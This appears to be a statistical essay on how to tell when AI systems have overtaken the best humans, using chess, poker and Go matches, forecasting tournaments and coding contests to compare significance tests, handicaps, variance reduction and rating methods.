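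IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) dates the overtaking to October 2004, when the programs won in Bilbao. ChessBase's *Feeding frenzy in Bilbao* reports that Hydra and Fritz each scored 3½ out of 4. David Levy, who had won a famous bet against chess computers in 1978, agreed that the machines were clearly stronger than the humans there. But in *Bilbao Man vs Machine* (2004), he argued that the 8½–3½ score overstated the gap because the grandmasters had not prepared enough, and that stronger players were needed. In ChessBase's *The Man vs Machine debate continues* (2004), Donninger wrote that two of the three grandmasters had told the organizers' side they did not care about losing. If so, the event was a poor test of whether a motivated champion would have lost.

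After the Adams match, the grandmaster John Nunn wrote to ChessBase that the end of such contests was approaching. He was more impressed by Fritz's performance on an ordinary laptop in Bilbao than by Hydra. The chess writer Mig Greengard thought the 5½–½ rout showed only that Hydra was very strong, and that a narrow win over a well-prepared Adams would have been more convincing. By November 2005, Levy saw little point in anyone outside the world's top ten playing a leading program, and wondered whether even ten was too many (*8:4 final score for the machines*, 2005).

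Another candidate date is 21 November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz in the second round at Bilbao. This is the last known human win over a leading program under normal tournament conditions. Levy (2005), the event's arbiter, reports that Ponomariov was a pawn up after six moves because Fritz had unwisely sacrificed one for faster development. But the date of the last win depends on how many games people played afterward. The table contains only 14 later games, counting the rest of the Bilbao event and Kramnik's match in Bonn. If a strong grandmaster still had a 10% chance of winning each game, there would be a 23% chance of no wins in 14 games. More games might have produced a win in 2007 or 2008.

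The answer also depends on how fast the games are played. The program Chess Genius knocked Kasparov out of a rapid tournament in 1994, a decade before any program had a convincing record at classical speed. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move, *The Kibitzer (2003)* held that a skilful human was still definitely stronger than a computer. Dates such as 1997, 2005 or 2010 may therefore be right for one target claim and wrong for another.

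### How early would each method have been right?

The table shows the figures an evaluator would have had after each event from 2004 on. The first two rows give the probability that the machine was stronger than a player rated 2810, and the other rows give how much money the bettor had.

| Method | October 2004 | June 2005 | November 2005 | December 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, all programs since 2004 pooled | 66% | 95% | 89% | 92% |
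| Glicko, most successful new version at the event | 72% | 91% | 53% | 62% |
| Bet started in 1996 | $0.21 | $1.62 | $6.16 | $13.87 |
| Bet started in 2004 | $5.70 | $43 | $164 | $370 |
| CUSUM, started in 1996 | $7.21 | $55 | $208 | $468 |
| Bet spread over ten starting dates | $2.03 | $14 | $53 | $120 |
| Bet started in 2004, at odds for a 2810 player | $0.56 | $2.71 | $1.06 | $1.48 |

None of the methods would have raised a false alarm in 1997. The pooled Bradley–Terry fit and CUSUM are the first to reach a verdict in the machines' favour, in June 2005, eight months after the Bilbao event that persuaded many observers. The bet spread over starting dates follows in November, thirteen months after Bilbao. It is the only successful bet that an evaluator could have made in 1996 with a 5% guarantee. All three verdicts come at least six months before Rybka passed Kasparov's record on the Swedish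 list.

All the June verdicts depend on the Adams match. Without it, the bet started in 2004 would not have passed $20 until 22 November 2005, in the third round of the second Bilbao event, and the Bradley–Terry probability at the end of 2006 would have been 67% instead of 92%. Greengard and others blamed Adams's defeat partly on poor preparation. An evaluator who excluded the match for that reason would have had a much weaker case from the remaining 30 games.

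The bet against equality succeeds because it tests a weaker claim. By late 2005 it had correctly shown that the programs were better than the grandmasters they had been playing. From the games played through the end of 2006, no method shows with 95% confidence that the programs were better than the best human in the world. That conclusion became safe only after programs had gained about another 100 rating points, which took about two years on the Swedish list. This fits Kramnik's account that winning became impossible within two or three years of his 2006 defeat.

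## Can a few games against top players be made to tell more?

After seventy-five classical games over ten years, it was still uncertain whether the chess programs of 2006 had passed the best human. Champions will not play the hundreds of games needed to settle such a question, so evaluators have looked for ways to learn more from each game or to use games that are easier to arrange.

### Taking out the luck of the cards

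Poker researchers faced a severe form of this problem. In heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, two players each receive two private cards and may bet any amount up to their whole stack. In the matches described here, a stack was 20,000 chips and the big blind, the larger of the two forced opening bets, was 100. Players measure their edge in thousandths of a big blind per hand, and professionals consider 50 large, but a player can win or lose 200 whole big blinds in a single hand.

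Organizers can cancel part of this luck with mirrored deals. Two professionals play the machine in separate rooms, and the cards the machine holds in one room go to the human in the other. Mirroring removes less luck than one might expect, because one professional may fold a hand on which the other stakes everything. It also needs human teammates who cannot talk to each other during play.

In April and May 2015, four leading professionals played 80,000 hands, with mirrored deals, against Claudico, a program by Tuomas Sandholm's group at Carnegie Mellon University. The humans finished 732,713 chips ahead, or 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and three of the four won. The university called the result a statistical tie because the lead was not significant at the usual 95% level. But Sam Ganzfried, who had worked on Claudico, described it in *Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit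 Texas Hold 'em Competition* as a fairly decisive human win, significant at the 90% level.

The test does not show that the result was a tie. A result that passes at 90% but not at 95% has a two-sided p-value between 0.05 and 0.10, so its one-sided p-value, the kind used for the chess and Go matches, is below 0.05. If neither side is favored beforehand, the probability that the humans were stronger is at least 95%. The interval for their lead runs from about zero to about 190 thousandths, nearly four times what professionals call a large edge. Calling the result a tie would be justified only if the whole interval were close to zero.

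In January 2017, Sandholm's group returned with Libratus, which beat four specialists in heads-up play by 1,766,250 chips over 20 days and 120,000 hands, again with mirrored deals. Each of the four lost individually. *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) reports a margin of 147 thousandths of a blind per hand and a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent. They probably weren't quite, since the professionals compared notes in the evenings and Libratus repaired gaps in its strategy overnight. But even if dependence had doubled the variance of the total, the p-value would have been about 0.009.

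Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018) went further in *AIVAT*, named after their estimator. It corrects the result of each hand in steps:

1. A rough valuation function estimates what the machine can expect to win from any position.
2. When a card is dealt, AIVAT subtracts the difference between the value after that card and the average value over all the cards that could have come. If the machine could expect to win 300 chips and a lucky card raises this to 900, AIVAT takes 600 off the result.
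3. It does the same for the machine's own random choices. If the machine bluffs 30% of the time in some position, the researchers know that probability, so they can subtract the luck of its having bluffed on this occasion.
4. It averages over the other hands the machine could have held, because the program's strategy specifies how it would have played each of them.

The corrections average zero with any valuation function because the researchers know the probabilities exactly. A poor valuation function leaves more noise in the result but does not bias it toward either side.

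The University of Alberta group used AIVAT for DeepStack, which played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals in late 2016. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program's winnings in chips were 492 thousandths of a blind per hand, give or take 220. After AIVAT the figure was 486, give or take 40. The correction made the biggest difference for individual players. The most successful professional finished his 3,000 hands ahead by about 515 thousandths per hand, but the AIVAT estimate for him was a loss of 70, give or take 119.

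### What a variance cut is worth

The number of hands needed to detect a lead δ with 80% power, using a one-sided test at the 5% level, is

n = 6.2 × σ²/δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of one hand and 6.2 is (1.645 + 0.84)². Cutting the variance σ² by a factor of ten therefore cuts the number of hands by ten.

DeepStack's interval of ±220 thousandths of a big blind per hand, over 44,852 hands, implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds per hand. Its interval of ±40 implies 4.3, and the Libratus p-value implies about 14. The table applies the formula to a lead of 50 thousandths of a big blind per hand and converts hands into days at the Libratus match's pace of 6,000 hands a day.

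| Measurement | Standard deviation of one hand | Hands needed | Days of play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won, DeepStack match | 24 big blinds | 1.4 million | 230 |
| Mirrored deals, Libratus match | 14 big blinds | 480,000 | 80 |
| AIVAT, DeepStack match | 4.3 big blinds | 46,000 | 8 |

The middle row comes from different players, so not all of its advantage over the first row is due to mirroring. The first and last rows use the same hands, and AIVAT made the estimate as precise as thirty times as many hands would have without it. Four professionals can play 46,000 hands in a little over a week, but thirty times as many would take them 230 days, and no professional would play for that long.

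AIVAT needs the machine's action probabilities for every hand it might have held, which many programs can't supply, and it doesn't remove the randomness in the human's choices. It also can't correct for which humans played. Most of DeepStack's opponents were professionals but not specialists in heads-up play, and only 11 of the 33 finished the 3,000 hands requested, so the more precise of the two poker results came against the weaker opponents.

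Chess and Go have no cards to correct for, so the closest equivalent is to balance colours and openings, as Fishtest does with its paired games. Testers reported two figures for how much pairing cuts variance. The lower one, 15%, would reduce the number of games that Deep Blue's 1997 match would have needed from 110 to about 94.

### Handicap games

When a machine wins nearly every even game, more even games add little information about how far ahead it is. If it leads by 600 Elo points, its opponent wins about 3% of games, and each game gives only about an eighth as much information as a game between equals. Games are most informative when each side wins about half of them, and a handicap can bring the contest close to that. The handicap that makes the two sides equal then measures the gap.

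In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, took a two-stone handicap against KataGo in a three-game match in Seoul. *2점 깔고 도전합니다* (2026), from the Korean news site 인사이트, reports that Shin chose the handicap himself. He thought an even game was impossible to win, three stones would favour him, and two were worth a try. He had five hours per game, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had to move within 20 seconds, and 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) adds that KataGo could not calculate while Shin was thinking.

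Shin had two stones in all three games, including the one he lost. The headline of 이데일리's report on the first game, *두 점 먼저 놓고도 못 넘은 AI의 벽* (2026), translates roughly as "the AI wall he couldn't clear even after placing two stones first". The head start was worth 17 points by the estimate in 羊城晚报, and 18½ according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), relaying the Yonhap news agency.

| Date | Handicap | Result | Points KataGo made up |
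|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Two stones | KataGo won by resignation | All of the head start |
| 19 July | Two stones | Shin won by 4½ points | 12½ to 14 |
| 21 July | Two stones | Shin won by 11½ points | 5½ to 7 |

Taken alone, Shin's 2–1 score implies a lead of 120 Elo points under these terms, but the exact 95% interval for his chance of winning a game runs from 9% to 99%. With a uniform prior, the probability that two stones made him the favourite is 69%. Deep Blue's two wins and one loss in 1997 give the same probability that it was the favourite.

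Converting this into a gap in even games requires an estimate of how many Elo points a stone is worth. DeepMind's 2016 paper on AlphaGo treated 230 Elo points as roughly one amateur rank, and by convention each rank of difference calls for one stone. Two stones are then worth about 460 points, so KataGo's estimated lead in even games is 460 − 120 = 340 points. The interval runs from 370 points behind to 850 ahead. Only evidence from outside these games, namely KataGo's record elsewhere and Shin's own judgement, rules out the lower end. A stone may also be worth more than 230 points between players this strong, because they rarely waste an advantage, and that would make the estimated lead larger.

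The result surprised people in Go. According to Yonhap, they had thought before the match that one win would be a success for Shin. The Korean newspaper *Chosun Ilbo*, which 观察者网 also cites, reported that KataGo had dominated professionals at two stones. Someone who gave Shin a 25% chance in each game should have given him about a 16% chance of winning at least two of the three. The result is therefore a reason to lower an estimate of the gap, though not by much.

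KataGo's limited time was a second handicap. In *Can't stop AI in Go*, Lee Sedol told the Korea JoongAng Daily that he had lost to an AI even with two stones, and that he later barely won a game in which the AI had 20 seconds a move and he had unlimited time. KataGo might have won the match with more time or if allowed to think during Shin's turns, so the 340 points describe KataGo under these limits.

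Several reports left out the handicap, which is misleading whether the human wins or loses. After the first game, the headline and summary of 이 (2026), *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*, presented the result as another defeat like Lee Sedol's in 2016, which understates the strength of an AI that had won after giving Shin a two-stone handicap. In September, PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* opened by reporting that on 21 July Shin had become the first human to defeat KataGo. But Shin had already beaten it on 19 July, and Kellin Pelrine had won 14 of 15 games against it without handicap stones in earlier adversarial experiments. A reader of that opening would conclude that a human had retaken the lead at Go, but the match was evidence that the best human needs about two stones and generous time limits to compete.

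Fixed handicaps waste games if the organizers guess wrong. In April 2026 Startup Recipe, a Korean start-up news site, published a notice for a match with a better design. Seven professionals in turn would play an AI running on one graphics card, and the handicap would move by one stone after each result, so it would tend towards the level at which the sides are equal. At 230 points a stone, seven games near that level would measure it to within about 1.1 stones. Since each professional plays once, the result would measure the AI against professionals in general, not against the best one.

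### Chess at odds

The chess program Rybka played a series of such matches against grandmasters. In 2007 it gave Jaan Ehlvest, rated about 2600, a pawn in every game and won 5½–2½. That score corresponds to a 137-point rating advantage, so Rybka performed at about 2740 while a pawn down. To estimate its strength in normal chess, we add the value of a pawn in rating points. Moving first is worth about 35 points, and Rybka's successor Rybka 4 valued the starting position at 0.20 pawns in White's favour, which suggests roughly 175 points for a whole pawn. That would put Rybka at about 2915, close to its 2902 rating on the Swedish list.

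Part of that agreement is luck, because with eight games the standard error is about 85 points, and the value of a pawn is a rough extrapolation. Still, the match gave evidence on a scale tied directly to human ratings, and games without a handicap would have needed a much larger sample to provide it.

Vadim Milov, rated 2705, was a stronger opponent, and he beat Rybka 4½–3½ in 2008. In most of the games Rybka began either a pawn down or with a rook against a bishop or knight, and in the others Milov had White. Because the score combines these conditions, it doesn't measure what any one of them was worth. If we treat them as a single average handicap, Rybka performed at about 2660, 140 points below the world's best. Rybka was then stronger than the top humans in normal chess only if that handicap was worth more than 140 points, which is probably true but can't be established from these eight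 games.

Playing with a handicap is also a skill. In his second game Shin chose an opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up, and he said afterwards that the plan had worked. In the third game he avoided fights and defended territory. A player who protects a lead well may need fewer stones than an equally strong player who does not, so the match score reflects both preparation and the gap in strength, with no way to separate them.

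### Judging the moves

A game produces one result but dozens of decisions. If a strong engine can judge each decision, even one game gives a large sample.

Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist who developed his method partly to detect cheating, explains it in *Time and Difficulty* (2024). An engine first assigns a value to every legal move in a position. The model then gives the best move a probability p₁ and each other move the probability

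p = p₁^exp((δ/s)^c),

where δ is how much worse that move is than the best one. The sensitivity s measures how small a difference the player notices, and the consistency c measures how reliably they avoid large mistakes. A third parameter, left out here, allows for moves that look attractive at first but are worse on deeper analysis. If the best move has a probability of 60% and the exponent for another move is 2, that move has a probability of 0.6², or 36%. For a player with a sharper eye, whose exponent is 4, it has 13%.

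Regan fitted these parameters to classical games from 2010 to 2019 between players of similar rating, in steps from 1025 to 2825. Running the model in reverse finds the rating whose typical play best matches the moves in a new set of games. He calls this an intrinsic performance rating, and it doesn't use the results of the games.

Moves within a game are not independent, because a player who misjudges a position often does so for several moves. Regan corrects for this. For example, if any two of a player's 34 moves have a correlation of 0.05, the formula used earlier for games within a match makes them equivalent to about 13 independent moves. That is still far more than the one result they produced.

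A hobbyist's analysis of the Deep Blue matches shows what can go wrong. In *Performancerating of Kasparov and Deep Blue in their matches*, JBNielsen had the chess engine Rybka 4 spend 30 seconds on each move of all 12 games, converted the average error into a rating, and warned readers not to take the results too seriously.

| Match | Score, Kasparov–Deep Blue | Kasparov's rating from moves | Deep Blue's rating from moves |
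|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 4–2 | 2661 | 2713 |
| 1997 | 2½–3½ | 2658 | 2837 |

In 1996 the method rated Deep Blue higher although it lost the match by two points, mainly because of the first game, in which Kasparov was rated 2168 and Deep Blue 3123. If the match figures are simple averages, Kasparov averaged about 2760 and Deep Blue about 2630 over the other five games. More than half of Kasparov's error in the first game came from one rook move, played when he was already losing by the equivalent of nearly two pawns. An average counts that error in full, even though the move could hardly change the result.

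Kasparov's resignation in the second game of 1997 was the most damaging decision of the match, but it didn't affect his rating for that game because resigning isn't a move. When JBNielsen added a losing move to represent it, Kasparov's rating for the game fell to 1026, the level of a beginner. JBNielsen also dropped a few moves near the end of some games, where the engine's values jumped about. Such choices can shift a rating by hundreds of points.

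### Who judges the judge?

The engine that judges the games should be stronger than both players, or it will count their best ideas as mistakes. Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko faced this objection in 2006 when they ranked the world chess champions with Crafty, a program weaker than many of them. They later repeated the analysis with stronger engines and got a largely similar ranking, so a weaker engine can still be useful. Its errors average out over thousands of positions, provided they do not favour one player's style.

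Using an engine to judge the moves in a match between a human and a machine may well favor the machine, because engines tend to choose similar moves, particularly when they are related. KataGo provides the win-rate graphs on the Korean channel that broadcast Shin's final game, according to 인사이트, and if it were used to judge its own moves, it would rate few of them as mistakes. Regan calibrated his ratings on humans up to 2825, so applying them to a machine beyond that level is also an extrapolation. When a new program is stronger than everything before it, evaluators have no suitable engine to judge it with until a better one appears.

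Go engines that estimate the score allow a simpler measure, the points lost per move. *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… '인간지능' 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026) reports that Shin's third game lasted 221 moves, which means KataGo gained about 0.06 points on him for each of his moves. In the second game, which lasted nearly 300, it gained about 0.09. But *Derived Metrics for the Game of Go* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) cautions that this measure can't rate a player by itself, because it also depends on the type of game. A quiet game offers fewer chances to lose points than a fight across the whole board.

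They also point out that most engines choose moves by the probability of winning, not the margin. Once that probability reaches about 98%, an engine will play slack moves that give away points without endangering the result. Humans do something similar when they simplify a won position. Points lost per move will therefore make a comfortable winner look weaker than they are, and a final margin of 11½ points doesn't mean that Shin could have spared a whole stone.

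Move quality also doesn't always predict results against a particular opponent. Many moves by KataGo's attacker, like Bronstein's pawn sacrifices at Aegon, would look poor to a judge but worked against the programs they targeted. A rating based on move quality estimates how a player would do against a typical opponent. The best human may be playing to exploit the machine, so for a claim about expected score against that player, the actual results matter more than the quality of the moves.

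### Games against weaker players

The easiest way to get a large sample is to have the program play people below the top. If a program is as strong as the champion, 100 games against opponents rated 400 points lower give about as much information about its strength as 33 games against the champion. Thirty-three games is several times as many as any champion has played against a program in a classical match.

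This calculation depends entirely on the Elo curve being accurate for very large rating gaps, where small errors in the curve can greatly change the estimated lead. Suppose a program is 700 points above its opponents, so that it should win 98.3% of games, but it loses 3% of all games to crashes, disconnections or rare blunders unrelated to the opponent's strength. It then wins 95.3%, which corresponds to a lead of about 520 points. That estimate is nearly 180 points too low, and playing more games won't correct it.

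The error can also favour the machine. A program beats weak players by punishing their mistakes and beats a champion by making few of its own, and it can be much better at one than the other. DeepStack won by an average of 486 thousandths of a blind per hand, largely because some players lost heavily. The estimate against its most successful opponent was 70, with an interval that included zero. The 70 is probably too low, because the best result among many players is partly luck, but the gap is too wide to use the average as an estimate of results against top players.

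Games against weaker players are more useful when the opponents cover a range of strengths and the program's score falls steadily as they get better, as on the Generals.io ladder. The evaluator then has to extrapolate the trend only a short distance. These games are least useful when every opponent is far below the top and the program wins nearly every game, because a program level with the champion and one 300 points ahead would have almost the same record. Against opponents 800 points below the champion, the first would win 99.0% of its games and the second 99.8%, a difference of about one game in 120.

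## Do these methods work for contests outside board games?

AI systems now also compete with experts in contests where the two sides never interact, unlike in chess, Go and poker. Each side makes its own forecasts or writes its own programs, and the organizers compare the scores. Each task, such as a forecasting question or a programming problem, then takes the place of a game. The earlier methods still work if there are enough independent tasks, but some of these contests have only one task.

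### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus runs forecasting tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and people estimate the probabilities of future events. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters (the "Pros") answered 99 of the same questions, and the bots could not see their answers. The organizers formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not affect which bots they picked. They combined each team's forecasts into one forecast per question.

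On a yes/no question, the bot team's score against the Pros is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability for it. If the Pros gave an event 80%, the bots gave it 70% and it occurred, the bots score 100 × ln(0.70/0.80), or about −13.

Over the 99 spring questions, the bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. A one-sided t-test, which compares the average with its standard error, gave a p-value of 0.247. A year earlier, the bots had averaged −20.03 over 93 questions, with an interval from −28.63 to −11.41. The p-value alone does not show that the gap had closed, just as the humans' poker lead over Claudico was not a tie. But the whole spring interval lies within five points of zero, and a score of −5 means giving the actual outcome about 5% less probability than the Pros did, so the remaining gap is probably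 small.

The Pros beat the bots on 64% of the questions, or about 63 of 99, although the two sides' average scores were nearly equal. The sign test gives a p-value of 0.005 for the win record, and a Bradley–Terry fit that counts each question as a game puts the Pros 97 Elo points ahead. The averages were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The target claim therefore has to specify whether "better" means closer to the truth on most questions or a better average score. Someone who bets on the forecasts should care about the average score, because rare large errors are expensive.

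The newest result is slightly closer to zero than the spring one. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports an average of −0.26 for the bot team and a two-sided p-value of 0.935. These figures imply a standard error of about 3.2, compared with 1.8 in spring, so the interval runs from roughly −6.6 to 6.1. The spring tournament is still better evidence of near parity because its standard error is smaller. The Pros did better individually than as a team. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four of ten did in summer.

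### Counting related questions once

Several forecasting questions often depend on the same event, such as a war or a fall in share prices. A team that misjudges that event will lose on all of them, but the t-test treats each loss as independent evidence.

The table shows two analyses of the spring result. The first column treats all 99 questions as independent. The second assumes they form 33 groups of three, with results so similar within each group that the group provides no more information than one question. This grouping is hypothetical and pessimistic, but a correlation of only 0.02 between every pair of questions would have about the same effect.

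| | 99 independent questions | 33 groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the bots' average score | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 95% interval | −4.9 to 2.4 | −7.7 to 5.2 |
| Probability that the Pros' average score is better | 75% | 65% |
| Won by the Pros | 63 of 99 | 21 of 33 |
| One-sided p-value, sign test | 0.005 | 0.08 |

Grouping the questions weakens both the evidence that the Pros were ahead and the evidence that the two teams were close. In the 2025 result, however, the Pros were still clearly ahead with the 93 questions in 31 groups, as the interval runs from −35 to −5.

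### A human baseline from 2024

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are generated automatically from data such as share prices. It scores forecasts by squared error, so lower scores are better, and adjusts for question difficulty.

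In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Resampling the questions gave one-sided p-values of 0.41 for the best system, made by Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind.

The superforecasters and the AI systems answered different questions, however. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis, found that 39 superforecasters forecast once, in July 2024, and that 57 of their market questions had been resolved. AI systems answered up to 3,076 market questions across 33 later rounds. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that every claim of parity therefore compares improving AI systems with an old measurement of human performance. Good Judgment has a commercial interest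 because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but the Institute also lists the age of the baseline as a caveat and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

Without shared questions, the comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment, which for market questions subtracts the market's own error. By this measure, the superforecasters beat the market by 0.0173 (interval 0.0016 to 0.0354) and Cassi's system beat it by 0.0220 (0.0055 to 0.0403). Based on these intervals, the probability that Cassi's system is better on market questions is only about 65%.

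Both had seen a market price before forecasting, so a system could score well by copying it. Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters did before the correction.

The published index can also mislead, much as the Swedish chess list did. The superforecasters' score fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts. The scale had shifted because the pool of questions had become harder.

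### One problem, many entrants

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo bring together some of the world's best competitive programmers. The heuristic division sets a single problem that no one is expected to solve perfectly, and the highest score wins. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the ten-hour contest with 1.81 trillion points, according to GovTech's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions*. An OpenAI model came second with 1.65 trillion, ahead of the other 11 human finalists.

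The 9.5% margin has no standard error because it comes from a single problem, which isn't enough to estimate how much the gap varies between problems. Adding more human entrants wouldn't fix this. Suppose an AI would beat every human on 40% of the problems that organizers might set and finish in the middle on the rest. It would win 40% of contests whether 12 people entered or 800. Sakana AI reported that its agent finished ahead of all 804 human participants in another AtCoder contest. That result is strong evidence that the agent was the best on that problem, but much weaker evidence that it would win on a different one.

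In 2026 OpenAI's system won the heuristic division by a wide margin, even though the organizers had chosen a problem designed to help humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho guessed that humans would need at least a few more days to match its score. Extra time is a kind of handicap, and it measures the lead more meaningfully than points do.

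Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, while the best human solved three for 4,300, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). None of the 12 finalists solved the two problems that the best human missed.

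A sign test between the system and the best human uses only the two problems on which they differed, so its p-value is ¼. It would have been 1/32 even if the human had solved nothing. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that an Nvidia system also beat the top student at the 2026 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for secondary-school students, scoring 535.4 out of 600 against 498.27. The team prepared on the 2025 problems and then competed during the 2026 event under the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions, so the system could not have trained on the answers.

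If each contest counts as one game, AI systems have a 3–0 record in 2026, which has a p-value of 0.125, the same as AlphaGo's sweep of Ke Jie. As with AlphaGo, other evidence makes the conclusion much stronger. OpenAI's systems rose from the 49th percentile at the 2024 Olympiad to the 98th in 2025, and in Tokyo the winning system solved problems that nobody else in the field solved. AI systems have overtaken the best humans in contests of this kind, but three contest scores don't measure how large the lead is.

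### Programs that fight each other

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models by having them write programs that compete in games such as poker and simulated tank combat. Eight models competed against each other in six different games. Each pair played ten 15-round tournaments per game, and the models could revise their programs between rounds. The researchers estimated each model's Elo rating by maximum likelihood from the 1,680 tournaments.

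The models did badly against programs written by human experts. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, won no rounds against one such program. The researchers then built two ladders of human programs, 58 for the game RobotRumble and 264 for Core War, and let models climb by beating one program after another. No model reached the top of either ladder. The paper calls GPT-5 mini's ranks, 57th and 260th, the best results, but the ranks match the models' ratings in the main contest much better if 1st is the top rank. The best results would then be Claude Sonnet 4.5's 43rd in RobotRumble and GPT-5's 201st in Core War.

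The conditions favoured the models, which could study the logs and rewrite their code after every round while the human programs stayed fixed, so poor preparation can't explain the human lead. But both ladders together cover only two games, so they provide little evidence of how experts would do in the other four.

The ratings between models show how much the choice of sample matters, because here the groups are known. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall rating of 1389 and GPT-5 has 1360, but Claude was 442 points ahead in Core War and 351 behind in poker. The table first treats the tournaments as the independent sample, then the arenas.

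| | Tournaments as the sample | Arenas as the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 420 per model | 6 |
| Claude's estimated lead | 29 points | 32 points |
| Standard error | 26 | 110 |
| 95% interval | −22 to 80 | −251 to 314 |
| Probability that Claude is stronger | 87% | 61% |

The first column is the right one for the claim that Claude is better across these six games, and the second for the claim that it is better at this kind of programming in general. More tournaments in the same arenas would narrow only the first interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lead over its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, holds up after the regrouping because it is consistent across arenas. Sonnet 4.5 was ahead in all six, by an average of about 200 points with a standard error of 55.

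### Judges, pay and effort

Some tasks have no rule that settles who did better, so people must judge. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty expert reviewers grade anonymized solutions to ten problems. The best system answered nine correctly, two more than in the previous round. The problems were new each time. If the two sets were equally hard, a system that had not improved would still get at least two more right about 29% of the time.

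Reviewers can also be wrong or disagree, and a bias they share doesn't shrink as the number of problems grows. Removing names doesn't hide who wrote a solution if reviewers can recognize a machine's style. An evaluator should have several reviewers grade some of the same solutions and publish how often they agree. When experts compete too, their solutions should go through the same process.

Experts' effort varies more in these contests than in a championship match. At AtCoder in 2026, first prize was 1 million yen, with another 600,000 if the winner also beat the AI. ForecastBench's human baseline, by contrast, comes from people who forecast on a single occasion. The machines' resources also vary. OpenAI's AtCoder system used extra computing power during the contest, and Sakana AI spent $1,300 on one problem. A target claim should therefore state the humans' pay and time and the machine's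 computing budget.

### When the model is gone before the study ends

Longer studies give tighter estimates, but a model may be obsolete before the study ends. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the score on a single question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. The formula used for poker gives about 510 questions to detect an average lead of two points with 80% power. At 99 shared questions a season and three seasons a year, collecting that many would take about twenty months. The best bot run by Metaculus itself in spring used GPT-5.1, and by October First Proof was testing GPT-6 Astra.

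Pooling seasons gives a larger sample but changes what the average measures. The bot team scored −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0 in the four tournaments up to mid-2025, then −1.25 and −0.26 in 2026. The average of all six, about −10, combines different bots, so it doesn't measure the strength of any one season's team.

One solution is to make the claim about a procedure for choosing bots, such as "the ten bots that did best on the other questions this season". The claim then still makes sense as models change, although each season needs its own estimate. Another is to keep one old model in every season, so that evaluators can tell whether scores rose because the bots improved or because the questions got easier. The new version can then enter as a new player, linked to the old one through the tasks they share.

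Evaluators can also store the tasks and the humans' answers, then test new models on the same tasks later. This works for programming problems only if they stay out of the models' training data. It is riskier for forecasting, since a newer model's training data may include the outcomes.

### Matching the method to the contest

The Bradley–Terry model suits coding duels such as CodeClash because every program plays every other program many times, the order of the results doesn't matter, and each AI model can have one fixed strength per arena. An evaluator should fit each arena separately and use the differences between arenas to measure uncertainty, as in the second column of the table.

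Glicko suits regular programming contests, where hundreds of people return and their skills change. Each contest can serve as a rating period, but counting a ranking as a separate win over everyone below makes the rating look too certain. If the first place won by Sakana AI's agent counted as 804 wins over established players of average strength, the agent's rating deviation would fall from 350 points to 12 after one problem. If the contest counted as a single game, the deviation would fall only to about 247.

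Sequential tests suit forecasting because questions resolve over months and people want to know who is ahead before the end. Early rankings have already misled observers. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on ForecastBench's preliminary list, but by April three had slipped below as more questions resolved, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). A test based on e-values would allow early checks, provided that the evaluator places one bet on each group of related questions. Both sides make these forecasts before any of the questions resolve, so if the first goes against the bots, the others probably will too, and separate bets on them would no longer be fair.
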